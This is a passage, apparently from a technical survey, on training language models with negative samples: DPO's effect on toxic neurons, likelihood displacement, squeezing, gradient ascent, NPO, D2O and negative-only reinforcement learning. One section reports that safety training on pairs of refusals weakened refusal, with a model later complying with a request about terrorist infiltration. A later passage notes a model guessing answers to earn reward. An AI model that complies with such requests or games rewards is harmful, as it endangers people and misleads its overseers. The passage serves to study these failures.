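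DPO barely changed these vectors or the rest of the model's weights. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden state that made the toxic neurons less active. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the ability to write toxic text instead of removing it. To test the idea, they made seven of the most toxic neurons ten times as sensitive. The last row of the table shows that toxicity returned to its original level, while perplexity stayed the same.

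Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this explanation incomplete. They trained four models on pairs made in the same way. They then set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average values after DPO, and measured how much of the reduction in toxicity this reproduced. The toxicity scores come from Detoxify. The table shows ordinary perplexity, converted from the logarithms given in the paper.

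| Model | Toxicity, before and after DPO | Perplexity | F1 | Share of reduction from toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 21.8 → 23.3 | 0.193 → 0.195 | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 100 → 172 | 0.231 → 0.228 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 5.8 → 7.5 | 0.221 → 0.223 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 7.0 → 14.7 | 0.225 → 0.221 | 3.1% |

Most of the effect came from small changes across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the hidden state away from toxicity, and the rest moved it towards toxicity. Copying only the first group's changes into the original models reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, and by more in two models. This is partly to be expected, since Yang and colleagues selected that group because its changes reduced toxicity.

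The conversion to ordinary perplexity also shows that fluency suffered more in some newer models. Perplexity rose by 7% in GPT-2 but more than doubled in Llama-3.1-8B, while F1 hardly changed. Results from GPT-2 alone would understate the risk this kind of training poses to fluency.

### English pairs and other languages

Training on Lee and colleagues' pairs, which are all in English, also reduced toxicity in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained multilingual models on these pairs and tested them with toxic prompts in 17 languages. The first column of results shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

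| Model | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.74 → 23.68 | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.56 → 25.38 | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.07 → 21.59 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.27 → 19.93 | 0.803 → 0.743 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.84 → 18.32 | 0.781 → 0.660 |

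Toxicity fell less in the larger models. Li and colleagues think this is because they trained under 2% of the parameters in those models, but all the parameters in the smaller ones. Perplexity rose in every model, and Llama 3 and Aya-23 produced noticeably less varied continuations.

The method transfers because languages share parts of the network. In mGPT, Li and colleagues found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that responded to toxic prompts and promoted related toxic words in several languages at once. Lowering their activations by hand cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032. This result need not contradict Yang and colleagues, since sharply reducing a few neurons' activations can have a strong effect even if DPO itself changes them only a little.

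Transfer was better for languages that mGPT represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by how often they could identify a sentence's English translation from the model's representation of it, and found a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least. English pairs may also work less well against culturally specific insults, but the study did not analyse these separately.

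### Likelihood displacement in a single word

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of positive samples during training meant to favour them. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the probability shifts to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

The simplest case has answers of one token. The model computes the logit of each token $z$ by multiplying the token's own vector $w_z$ by the hidden state $h$:

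$$s_z = w_z \cdot h$$

The difference between the log-probabilities of the positive and negative tokens is then $(w_+ - w_-) \cdot h$. To increase it, training moves the hidden state in the direction $w_+ - w_-$. But every token shares this hidden state, so every logit changes:

$$\Delta s_z \propto w_z \cdot (w_+ - w_-)$$

Any third token whose vector points in the same direction as the difference therefore gains, whether or not it is a good answer.

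Suppose training favours "No" over "Never". The vectors below are invented, with the first number roughly standing for strength of denial. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(-1, 0)$, which points towards less denial. Starting from a hidden state of $(-1.5, 5)$, the probabilities change as follows:

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Probability at the start | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
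| After moving one unit along the difference | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| After moving two units | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.88 |

The ratio of the probability of "No" to that of "Never" rises from 4.5 to 12 and then to 33, so the loss falls at every step, but the model ends up saying "Yes".

The example keeps the token vectors fixed. Real training also updates them, which pushes the positive token up, so displacement occurs only if the movement of the hidden state outweighs this. In their full derivation, Razin and colleagues show that the positive token is more likely to lose probability the larger this sum is:

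$$w_+ \cdot w_- + \sum_{z \neq +,-} p(z)\; w_z \cdot (w_+ - w_-)$$

The first term is large when the positive and negative tokens have similar vectors. The second is large when the vectors of other probable tokens point in the direction of the difference between those two vectors.

They tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred answer, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

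| Model | Preferred over | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
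| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

Earlier papers attributed displacement to small models, conflicts between many training samples, or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. These factors may make it worse, but none is necessary. Displacement occurred in an eight-billion-parameter model with a single training pair, and in models that had not gone through the initial fine-tuning.

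The "Yes" over "No" results show that displacement can be very large and still harmless, because the probability moved to the same word with different capitals or spacing. Opposite meanings made the result of displacement more acceptable but did not prevent it.

### Measuring similarity with hidden states

For longer answers, displacement also depends on the hidden states that the model computes as it reads each answer. Razin and colleagues turned this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the hidden states for the positive answer, does the same for the negative, and multiplies the two sums. It then subtracts the squared length of the positive's sum:

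$$\mathrm{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2, \qquad H^{\pm} = \sum_k h(x, y^{\pm}_{<k})$$

Here $h(x, y_{<k})$ is the hidden state after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, which predicts more displacement.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in a general preference dataset and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The positives lost more probability as the group's score rose, but gained probability with the lowest-scoring pairs. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of the final hidden states alone predicted displacement.

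Length strongly affects the score. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a positive of 20 tokens and a negative of 40 would score $20 \times 40 - 20^2 = 400$. With the lengths reversed, the score would be −800. Real hidden states usually point in broadly similar directions, so pairs with a longer negative tend to score high. A length-normalised version averages the hidden states instead of summing them, and would give 0 in both cases.

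### When training on refusals weakens refusal

Razin and colleagues then studied safety training. They gave unsafe requests to two chatbots that already refused most of them, and had each chatbot write two answers per request. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label.

DPO training meant only to increase refusals instead reduced the refusal rate on the training requests, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drop on new requests was similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes one case in which Gemma at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after training.

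In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training made the worse refusal less probable, but it also lowered the probability of the better one, and much of the lost probability went to compliant answers, similar to the case of "No" and "Never".

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a language-modelling loss on the positives also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

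The CHES filtering result is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters, but it is less clear that similarity between hidden embeddings was itself the problem. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low CHES scores, so the filter also selected the pairs that showed the model what to avoid. Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers, and refusal rates fell in both cases. Keeping only the mixed pairs might work nearly as well as filtering by CHES, in line with Haldar and colleagues' results on contrasting refusal with compliance.

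DPO does not always weaken safety in this way, and Razin and colleagues note that it has often worked well in practice. The danger seems greatest when a model already behaves well, because most of its sampled answers are then similar. Repeatedly training a model on its own answers could therefore cause this problem as the model improves.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offered a different explanation for the falling probability of positives, which they call the squeezing effect. When training makes an unlikely token even less likely, most of the probability it loses moves to the token that was already most likely.

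Suppose that after "You are a", "friend" has a probability of 0.9, "genius" 0.09, "table" 0.009 and "fool" 0.001. Lowering the log-probability of "fool" with a step of size 1 reduces its logit by 0.999. It raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.9 for "friend" and only 0.09 for "genius". The probability of "friend" rises to 0.95, while that of "genius", a harmless compliment, falls by more than half to 0.04. The probability of "fool" falls by less than 0.001. Unlikelihood training largely avoids this problem, because its update to "fool" would be a thousand times smaller.

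*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* uses the effect to explain why long DPO training on answers the model didn't generate makes even the desired answers less likely. The rejected answers in such data often have a low probability under the model from the start, and DPO lowers it further. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the argument to unlearning and reinforcement learning, which also directly lower the probability of some outputs.

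Squeezing does not fully explain displacement. Suppose "genius" is the positive in the example and "fool" the negative. The push on the negative raises the logit of "friend" by 0.9, but the push on the positive lowers it by the same amount. The combined step changes only the logits of "genius" and "fool", so "genius" must gain probability. Razin and colleagues proved that the positive token never loses probability in Ren and Sutherland's simplified setting, where the hidden state does not change, so displacement requires the hidden state to change.

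Squeezing may do more damage in longer answers, because the positive and negative then have different preceding words and the two pushes cancel less fully. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also warns against using the effect of one negative step to explain a whole training run, since the positives keep changing the model.

The two explanations suggest opposite precautions. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, similar pairs cause trouble. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, traces squeezing to easy negatives, to which the model already assigns low probability. These negatives should have little effect on training once the loss is small, but the effect can still be large enough to disrupt it.

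Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning the model on both the positive and the negative answers before DPO. This reduces squeezing because the negatives are more probable when DPO starts to push them down. The drawback for toxic text is that the model first has to learn to write it.

### Negative gradients in reinforcement learning

The same problem occurs in GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. When answers are simply right or wrong, GRPO raises the probability of every token in the right ones and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem on mathematics questions. They took one training step on each question, starting from the same model each time, and measured how the probability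 of the correct answers changed.

For some questions, the probability of the correct answer hardly rose or even fell. Without the penalty on wrong answers, many of these correct answers gained several times as much probability. The worst cases had wrong answers that were nearly right. One question asked how many odd primes are below 30, and the wrong answer followed the correct steps but left out 29 at the end. Penalising the whole answer also penalised words such as "odd" and "prime", which the correct answer needs.

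Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% on five mathematics tests after ordinary GRPO, but 39.8% when it learned only from correct answers, with no negatives. Deng and colleagues instead used a correction called NTHR, which reduces the penalty on the tokens most likely to make the correct answers less probable. They identified these tokens partly by how similar their hidden states were to those of the correct answers.

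| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The gains are consistent but small, and some depend on very few questions. For the 3B model, nearly all of the improvement came from a 12.5-point rise on one test, where scores move in steps of 2.5 points, so the rise reflects about five questions. The direct probability measurements are stronger evidence, since the correction improved them for every question tested.

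*SPS* (2026) describes squeezing in reinforcement learning as a loss of exploration, in which the model concentrates on answers it already favours. In detoxification, the equivalent would be safe replies becoming more alike. Llama 3 and Aya-23 became less diverse in their output after DPO, which is consistent with this, but other causes are just as plausible.

Other researchers have proposed changes to DPO itself. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm gives the negative too much influence, since lowering the negative's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 improves the loss as much as raising the positive's from 0.1 to 1. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for divergences that would stop DPO from driving the probabilities of both answers towards zero. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a second level of optimisation to control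 how the probabilities change.

### When close pairs help and when they harm

The argument for hard negatives is that a model can learn which difference matters only if there are few other differences. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) applies this idea to DPO. A model answers a prompt, and a reviser, usually a stronger model, improves the answer while changing as little as possible. The original answer becomes the negative and the revision the positive.

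This need not contradict the advice to remove similar pairs, because "similar" can refer to wording, meaning or hidden states. The number of edits between two answers did not predict displacement, so answers with similar wording need not have similar hidden states. Answers with opposite meanings can also have similar hidden states, since training for "Yes" over "No" caused one of the largest drops.

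Similarity in likelihood is different from similarity in hidden states. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) identifies two separate causes of displacement: wrong answers to which the model assigns low probability, and wrong answers whose hidden states resemble those of correct ones. Click's pairing rule avoids negatives that are much less probable than their positives, so it should reduce the first risk, but it does not control for similar hidden states.

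The one-token derivation suggests a way to reconcile the findings. Training moves the hidden state along the difference between the two answers, so its effect depends on what that difference represents. "No" and "Never" differ mainly in strength, and moving away from strong denial leads towards "Yes". "Friend" and "fool" differ mainly in whether they insult someone. If their vectors reflect this, training should favour other kind words, such as "genius", which would be acceptable even if "friend" lost some probability. A close pair would then be useful if its answers differ mainly in the property that training is meant to change, and dangerous otherwise.

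The dangerous case is a preference pair in which both responses are refusals, because neither has the unwanted attribute. Under the definition used for detoxification, the worse refusal is not a negative sample. A toxic paraphrase and a non-toxic one do differ in toxicity, so the collapse in refusals is only weak evidence against contrastive perplexity.

The effect also depends on which alternatives are available. If a refusal becomes less probable, the most obvious alternative is to comply, whereas a polite paraphrase can be replaced by hundreds of others. Mathematics is closer to the refusal case, because nearly every alternative to a correct answer is wrong. Edited summaries probably are too, since a wrong name has only one correct replacement. Displacement might help explain why Lakara and colleagues saw no benefit from negatives that differed only in false names.

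A difference in length could also make otherwise good pairs risky. A toxic version that adds insults to a plain sentence is longer than its positive, which raises the unnormalised CHES score. Making both versions about equally long is a simple precaution, and it also keeps the model from using length instead of toxicity to tell them apart.

A language-modelling loss on good text, like the one in Click, gives further protection. Standard DPO and the printed version of contrastive perplexity lack this term, so they depend more on the choice of pairs. Even with such a term, one pair can affect the answers to another prompt. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), training on a single pair raised the probability of the positive and of answers with similar meaning. When the model trained on many pairs together, their effects interfered, which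 the paper suggests as another possible cause of displacement.

The quality of the positives may matter more than how close the negatives are to them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO cannot be expected to produce answers much better than the positives it trains on, and that making the negatives worse helps little once the contrast is sufficient. If so, part of the advantage of carefully revised pairs may come from the quality of their positives. To separate these effects for toxicity, researchers could keep the plain sentences fixed, pair them with toxic versions that have high or low CHES scores, and measure both the toxicity of the model's replies and the probability of the plain sentences.

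## Training on negative samples alone

Positive samples are often harder to obtain than negative ones. Users report bad replies and testers can provoke them, but someone has to write or select a good reply. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred answers in human-labelled safety data were only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and that some were toxic. Training on such answers makes a model more likely to produce them. Several groups have therefore tried training models only on text the models should avoid.

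### Gradient ascent

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. It minimises the log-probability of each negative text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \log P(y^- \mid x)$$

This loss falls without limit as the probability of the negative approaches zero. It is −6.9 at a probability of one in a thousand and −13.8 at one in a million.

Gradient ascent on negative samples pushes a word's probability down harder as the word becomes less probable. The push in Click also gets stronger this way, but a margin stops it. Without a margin, gradient ascent keeps pushing on words that the model has almost stopped using, and every push changes parameters that the model also needs for other text.

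Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, trained the language model OPT-1.3B with gradient ascent on harmful replies. After about 200 batches, the loss on those replies had risen above 60. If this is the usual average per token, a typical token in those replies had a probability of about $10^{-26}$. The model still answered harmful prompts with other harmful text. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when its replies were only whitespace.

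Training on negative samples alone also damaged responses to harmless questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, one model trained this way just repeated the word "Answer".

Yao and colleagues accept nonsense as a reply to a harmful prompt. They argue that developers with few resources should stop harmful output first, because the damage from one bad reply can outweigh the benefit of many good ones. They report better alignment than reinforcement learning from human feedback with 2% of the computing time, but they count even a reply of whitespace as a success. They also train on ordinary prompts and replies to protect the model's other abilities, so their full method doesn't rely on negatives alone.

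### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, traced the collapse to the constant push of gradient ascent. Their method, NPO, starts from the DPO loss and drops the term for the positive answer. With $r$ as the negative's probability relative to a frozen reference model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

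It cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical. With $\beta = 1$, it drops to 0.002 once the negative has become 1,000 times less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.67 at that point, and reaches 0.02 only when the negative is $10^{20}$ times less probable, which is a factor of ten per token for a 20-token reply. In the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

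The fading slows the model's drift but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple classifier's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Doubling the distance covered in the first 100 steps would therefore take about 200 steps in total with gradient ascent and roughly 10,000 with NPO.

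One experiment tested NPO on forgetting facts, using Llama-2-7B-chat and TOFU, a dataset of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. The model first learned about all the authors and then had to forget some of them. A statistical test compared it with a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, and a p-value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting.

When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO with an added language-modelling loss on the remaining authors both passed and largely preserved general ability. Gradient ascent improved briefly and then deteriorated. On the 1% task, its best result came at the sixth training step.

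The added loss also improved forgetting, up to a weight of 2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes particular facts. With the added loss, the model answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent but false statements, whereas models trained with gradient ascent tended to produce repeated words or gibberish. The researchers set the weight of the loss to 5 to forget half of the authors and to 12 to forget 90%, so the model seems to have depended more on the text it was supposed to keep when it had more to forget.

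### Contrasting negatives with the model's own replies

TOFU measures forgetting, not harmfulness. Duan and colleagues tested a loss of the same form as NPO on harmful replies, alongside their own method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O). D2O keeps the human-labelled negatives and takes its positives from the model:

1. The model writes $K$ replies to each prompt. Some of the instructions for this step tell it to behave morally.
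2. The algorithm measures how much more or less probable each reply has become since training began, and averages the results.
3. Training increases the gap between this average and the same measure for the human-labelled negative.

With the original model as the reference, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} - \alpha \ln\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

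This method is DPO with the single positive reply replaced by an average over many replies. If one of the replies is harmful, the others dilute its effect. The main experiment used Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and about 14,000 prompts with 11 replies each.

In the table, reward models score harmfulness and helpfulness. These scores have no fixed scale, so only the differences between them matter. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

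| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | | 38.6 |
| Gradient ascent on negatives | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% | 38.6 |
| NPO-type loss on negatives | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on human-chosen positives | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% | 33.2 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% | 38.6 |
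| DPO with D2O's data | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% | 38.6 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% | 38.7 |
| D2O without the special instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% | not reported |

D2O produced the least harmful model, with some loss of helpfulness. The harmfulness scorer was trained on the same collection of data as the models, which could exaggerate the improvement. But two general reward models also gave the D2O model higher scores than the original model, and two human raters found its replies to 200 prompts less harmful than those of the original and of a model trained with DPO on the full dataset.

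Harmfulness, helpfulness and MMLU scores all barely changed under gradient ascent, which looks more like training that was too weak to do much than the catastrophic unlearning Duan and colleagues describe. The low win rate may reflect ties, since D2O without the special instructions won only 21.8% of comparisons even though GPT-4 judged 80% of its replies at least as good as the original model's.

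The last row also shows how much D2O depends on its positives. When the model wrote these replies without the special instructions, training hardly reduced harmfulness, and the NPO-type loss did better with no positives. D2O doesn't need people to write or choose good answers, but it still needs someone to tell the model what kind of answer to write.

Better positive samples mainly improved helpfulness. With Phi-3-mini, Duan and colleagues added higher-quality replies that GPT-4o had checked, and helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78 while harmfulness hardly changed, from −15.13 to −15.35. Similarly, with Alpaca, a small number of replies ($K$) was enough for satisfactory harmfulness scores but gave poor helpfulness.

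### Penalising wrong answers in mathematics

The best results for negatives alone come from mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B generate eight answers to each of 7,500 problems, and a program checked them. Negative sample reinforcement used only the wrong answers to update the model. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

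| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

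Training on wrong answers alone nearly matched PPO and GRPO, the standard methods, on a single attempt at MATH, and did slightly better than both with 256 attempts. Training on correct answers alone reduced the variety of solutions, and the model solved fewer MATH problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the differences at 256 attempts come down to a few problems.

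This training pushes negatives down much as gradient ascent does, but the negatives are the model's own current outputs. If "fool" has a probability of 0.3, the model writes it in 30% of samples, and each time the update lowers its logit by 0.7. The average push is therefore 0.21, or in general

$$p\,(1 - p)$$

When a word has a probability of 0.001, the average push on it is only 0.001, because the model almost never writes it. The push is also small for nearly certain words, such as those that grammar requires, so the model can learn from a wrong answer without losing ordinary language. Unlikelihood training, by contrast, pushes hardest on nearly certain words.

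Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain that this protection disappears with a fixed set of negatives because the same texts keep returning in training even after the model has stopped producing anything like them. To correct this, they multiply the update for each negative by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled, capped at 1. A negative that has become 1,000 times less probable then has a weight of 0.001, close to NPO's 0.002 with $\beta = 1$. When they trained Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems without this correction, its accuracy fell substantially as it moved away from the model that had written the answers.

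As in unlikelihood training, the lost probability goes mostly to words that the model already favours, which works well if these are good alternatives. This suited the untrained Qwen model, which could already solve 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so it mostly needed to produce its correct solutions more often. Zhu and colleagues describe the method as refining existing knowledge instead of adding new behaviour.

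Mathematics has another advantage because answers can be checked automatically. A string of random characters is a wrong answer, so training penalises it, whereas a toxicity classifier would probably label it harmless. A model that avoids every wrong answer in mathematics must give right ones, but a model that avoids toxic text can still give useless replies.

Training on negatives alone doesn't always work. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of training steps, but not when they included correct answers at a tenth of the weight. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Training on wrong answers alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though less than training on correct and wrong answers together. It made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled reasoning model,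 worse. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and ended up writing garbled text.

Tang and colleagues explain that constantly penalising probable words eventually shifts probability to irrelevant ones. Training also penalises garbled answers, but suppressing one leaves countless others, and without correct answers to learn from, nothing makes sensible text more likely again.

### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

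In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) uses results like these to argue that safety training should concentrate on what people reject. Which reply is better depends on who is asking and why, and on trade-offs between qualities such as accuracy, tone and length. A preference label reduces all of this to a single choice. A model can then learn a superficial pattern, such as agreeing with the user, and more labels of the same kind may only reinforce it.

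Cheng holds that prohibitions are separate and checkable. A reader can see that a reply contradicts itself or reveals a private address without knowing the ideal reply. Each new prohibition can only shrink the set of permitted replies. Pretraining has already taught the model to write, so if training rules out enough bad replies, a competent model should usually produce an acceptable one.

The argument applies well to mathematics and to contradictions in dialogue, which people can often identify without agreeing on the best reply. It applies less well to toxicity, because whether a slur is an insult depends on the speaker and the context. Gugg and colleagues compared two toxicity classifiers and found that they agreed only weakly.

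A more basic problem is that ruling out more replies does not necessarily raise the share of good ones among those that remain. A reply containing only whitespace, or a refusal to answer any question, breaks no rule against insults, false statements or private information. Rules against empty, irrelevant and unhelpful replies would exclude these, but a rule against unhelpful replies is a preference for helpful ones stated negatively, and applying it requires the same judgement about the user and the situation that Cheng considers too complex to specify.

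Training changes parameters that many replies share, so making one prohibited reply less probable can make another more probable, as happens in likelihood displacement. After 200 batches, OPT-1.3B had practically no chance of producing the harmful replies in its training data, but it still wrote other harmful ones.

The experiments that Cheng cites also use more positive guidance than the argument suggests. D2O depends on instructed replies, NPO worked best with ordinary text, Yao and colleagues included normal prompts and replies, and KTO uses both desirable and undesirable answers. When the plain paraphrases were removed from contrastive perplexity training, the model produced only meaningless characters. With LOT, the model stayed fluent without the attracting term, but training still included a language-modelling loss.

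Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may require positive signals, and proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. The experiment with Phi-3-mini supports that division, since better positive samples changed helpfulness far more than harmfulness. But fluency also needs positive signals. The model gains it in pretraining, and a method that uses only negative samples has to avoid destroying it.

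### Training only on the least toxic samples

The opposite approach leaves negatives out of the loss. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (*LLM See, LLM Do*, 2024) collected several continuations of each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, kept the least toxic one and fine-tuned models on it in the ordinary way. The continuations came either from one model or from five. As a control, they trained models on randomly chosen continuations.

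The table gives expected maximum toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model in training | Source of continuations | Before | Random choice | Least toxic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | one model | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | one model | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | five models | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | five models | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

Toxicity fell by 21 to 29 points, or 29% to 40% of its original level. Using random continuations instead hardly helped Llama and made Mixtral worse, so the improvement came from the selection. The classifier's judgement of the rejected texts affected training only by determining which texts were left out.

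However, the remaining scores are high, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether selecting for one property changed others. One of their examples replaces an abusive political rant with a refusal to write profanity. If many of the least toxic continuations were refusals, part of the improvement may come from the model declining more often.

Le Roux and colleagues point out that training on positives alone is stable because its loss has a limit, reached when the model reproduces the distribution of the selected texts. This also limits progress, so to improve further the model has to generate new samples, and for difficult prompts there may be few good ones to select.

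In a rough comparison on Alpaca, training on human-chosen positives alone reduced harmfulness to −0.35, compared with −0.91 for the NPO-type loss on negatives and −1.02 for DPO with both. Fine-tuning on the positives also lowered the MMLU score from 38.6 to 33.2, perhaps because of the quality of those answers. The three methods differ much less from each other in harmfulness than any of them does from D2O, so the source of the positives seems to matter more than whether they are included.

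In mathematics, Tang and colleagues found that training on correct answers alone made models more certain and their answers shorter. Qwen3-8B-Base began to guess results without working through the problem, which sometimes earned the reward but reduced its accuracy on most test problems. The distilled model did better on new problems after training on wrong answers alone than on correct answers alone, although both harmed it.

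Training on both correct and wrong answers worked best on all three models. Of the weightings Tang and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving wrong answers twice the weight of correct ones produced the best result. They also concentrated the extra weight on unlikely words in correct answers and likely words in wrong ones, then reduced it as training went on. This raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on five reasoning tests from 44.1 to 48.7. Weighting negatives this heavily may not suit detoxification, where nonsense can pass as harmless and training relies more on positive samples to keep the text readable.

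## Subtracting a model of undesired text during generation

Developers can steer the main model away from undesired text without training it. Each time the model chooses a token, they correct its probabilities using a second model that has learned to write undesired text. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) proposed the best-known version, which was one of the methods compared with Click.

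### The DExperts formula

DExperts uses an expert, which has learned from harmless comments, and an anti-expert, which has learned from toxic ones. For each new token, both read the same text as the main model, and the algorithm combines the three sets of logits:

$$\tilde{s} = s + \alpha\,(s^{+} - s^{-})$$

Here $s$ comes from the main model, $s^+$ from the expert and $s^-$ from the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In terms of probabilities, this means

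$$\tilde{P} \propto P\left(\frac{P^{+}}{P^{-}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

LOT uses the same three kinds of model, but during training. The table applies the formula to the LOT example's distributions for the word after "You are a".

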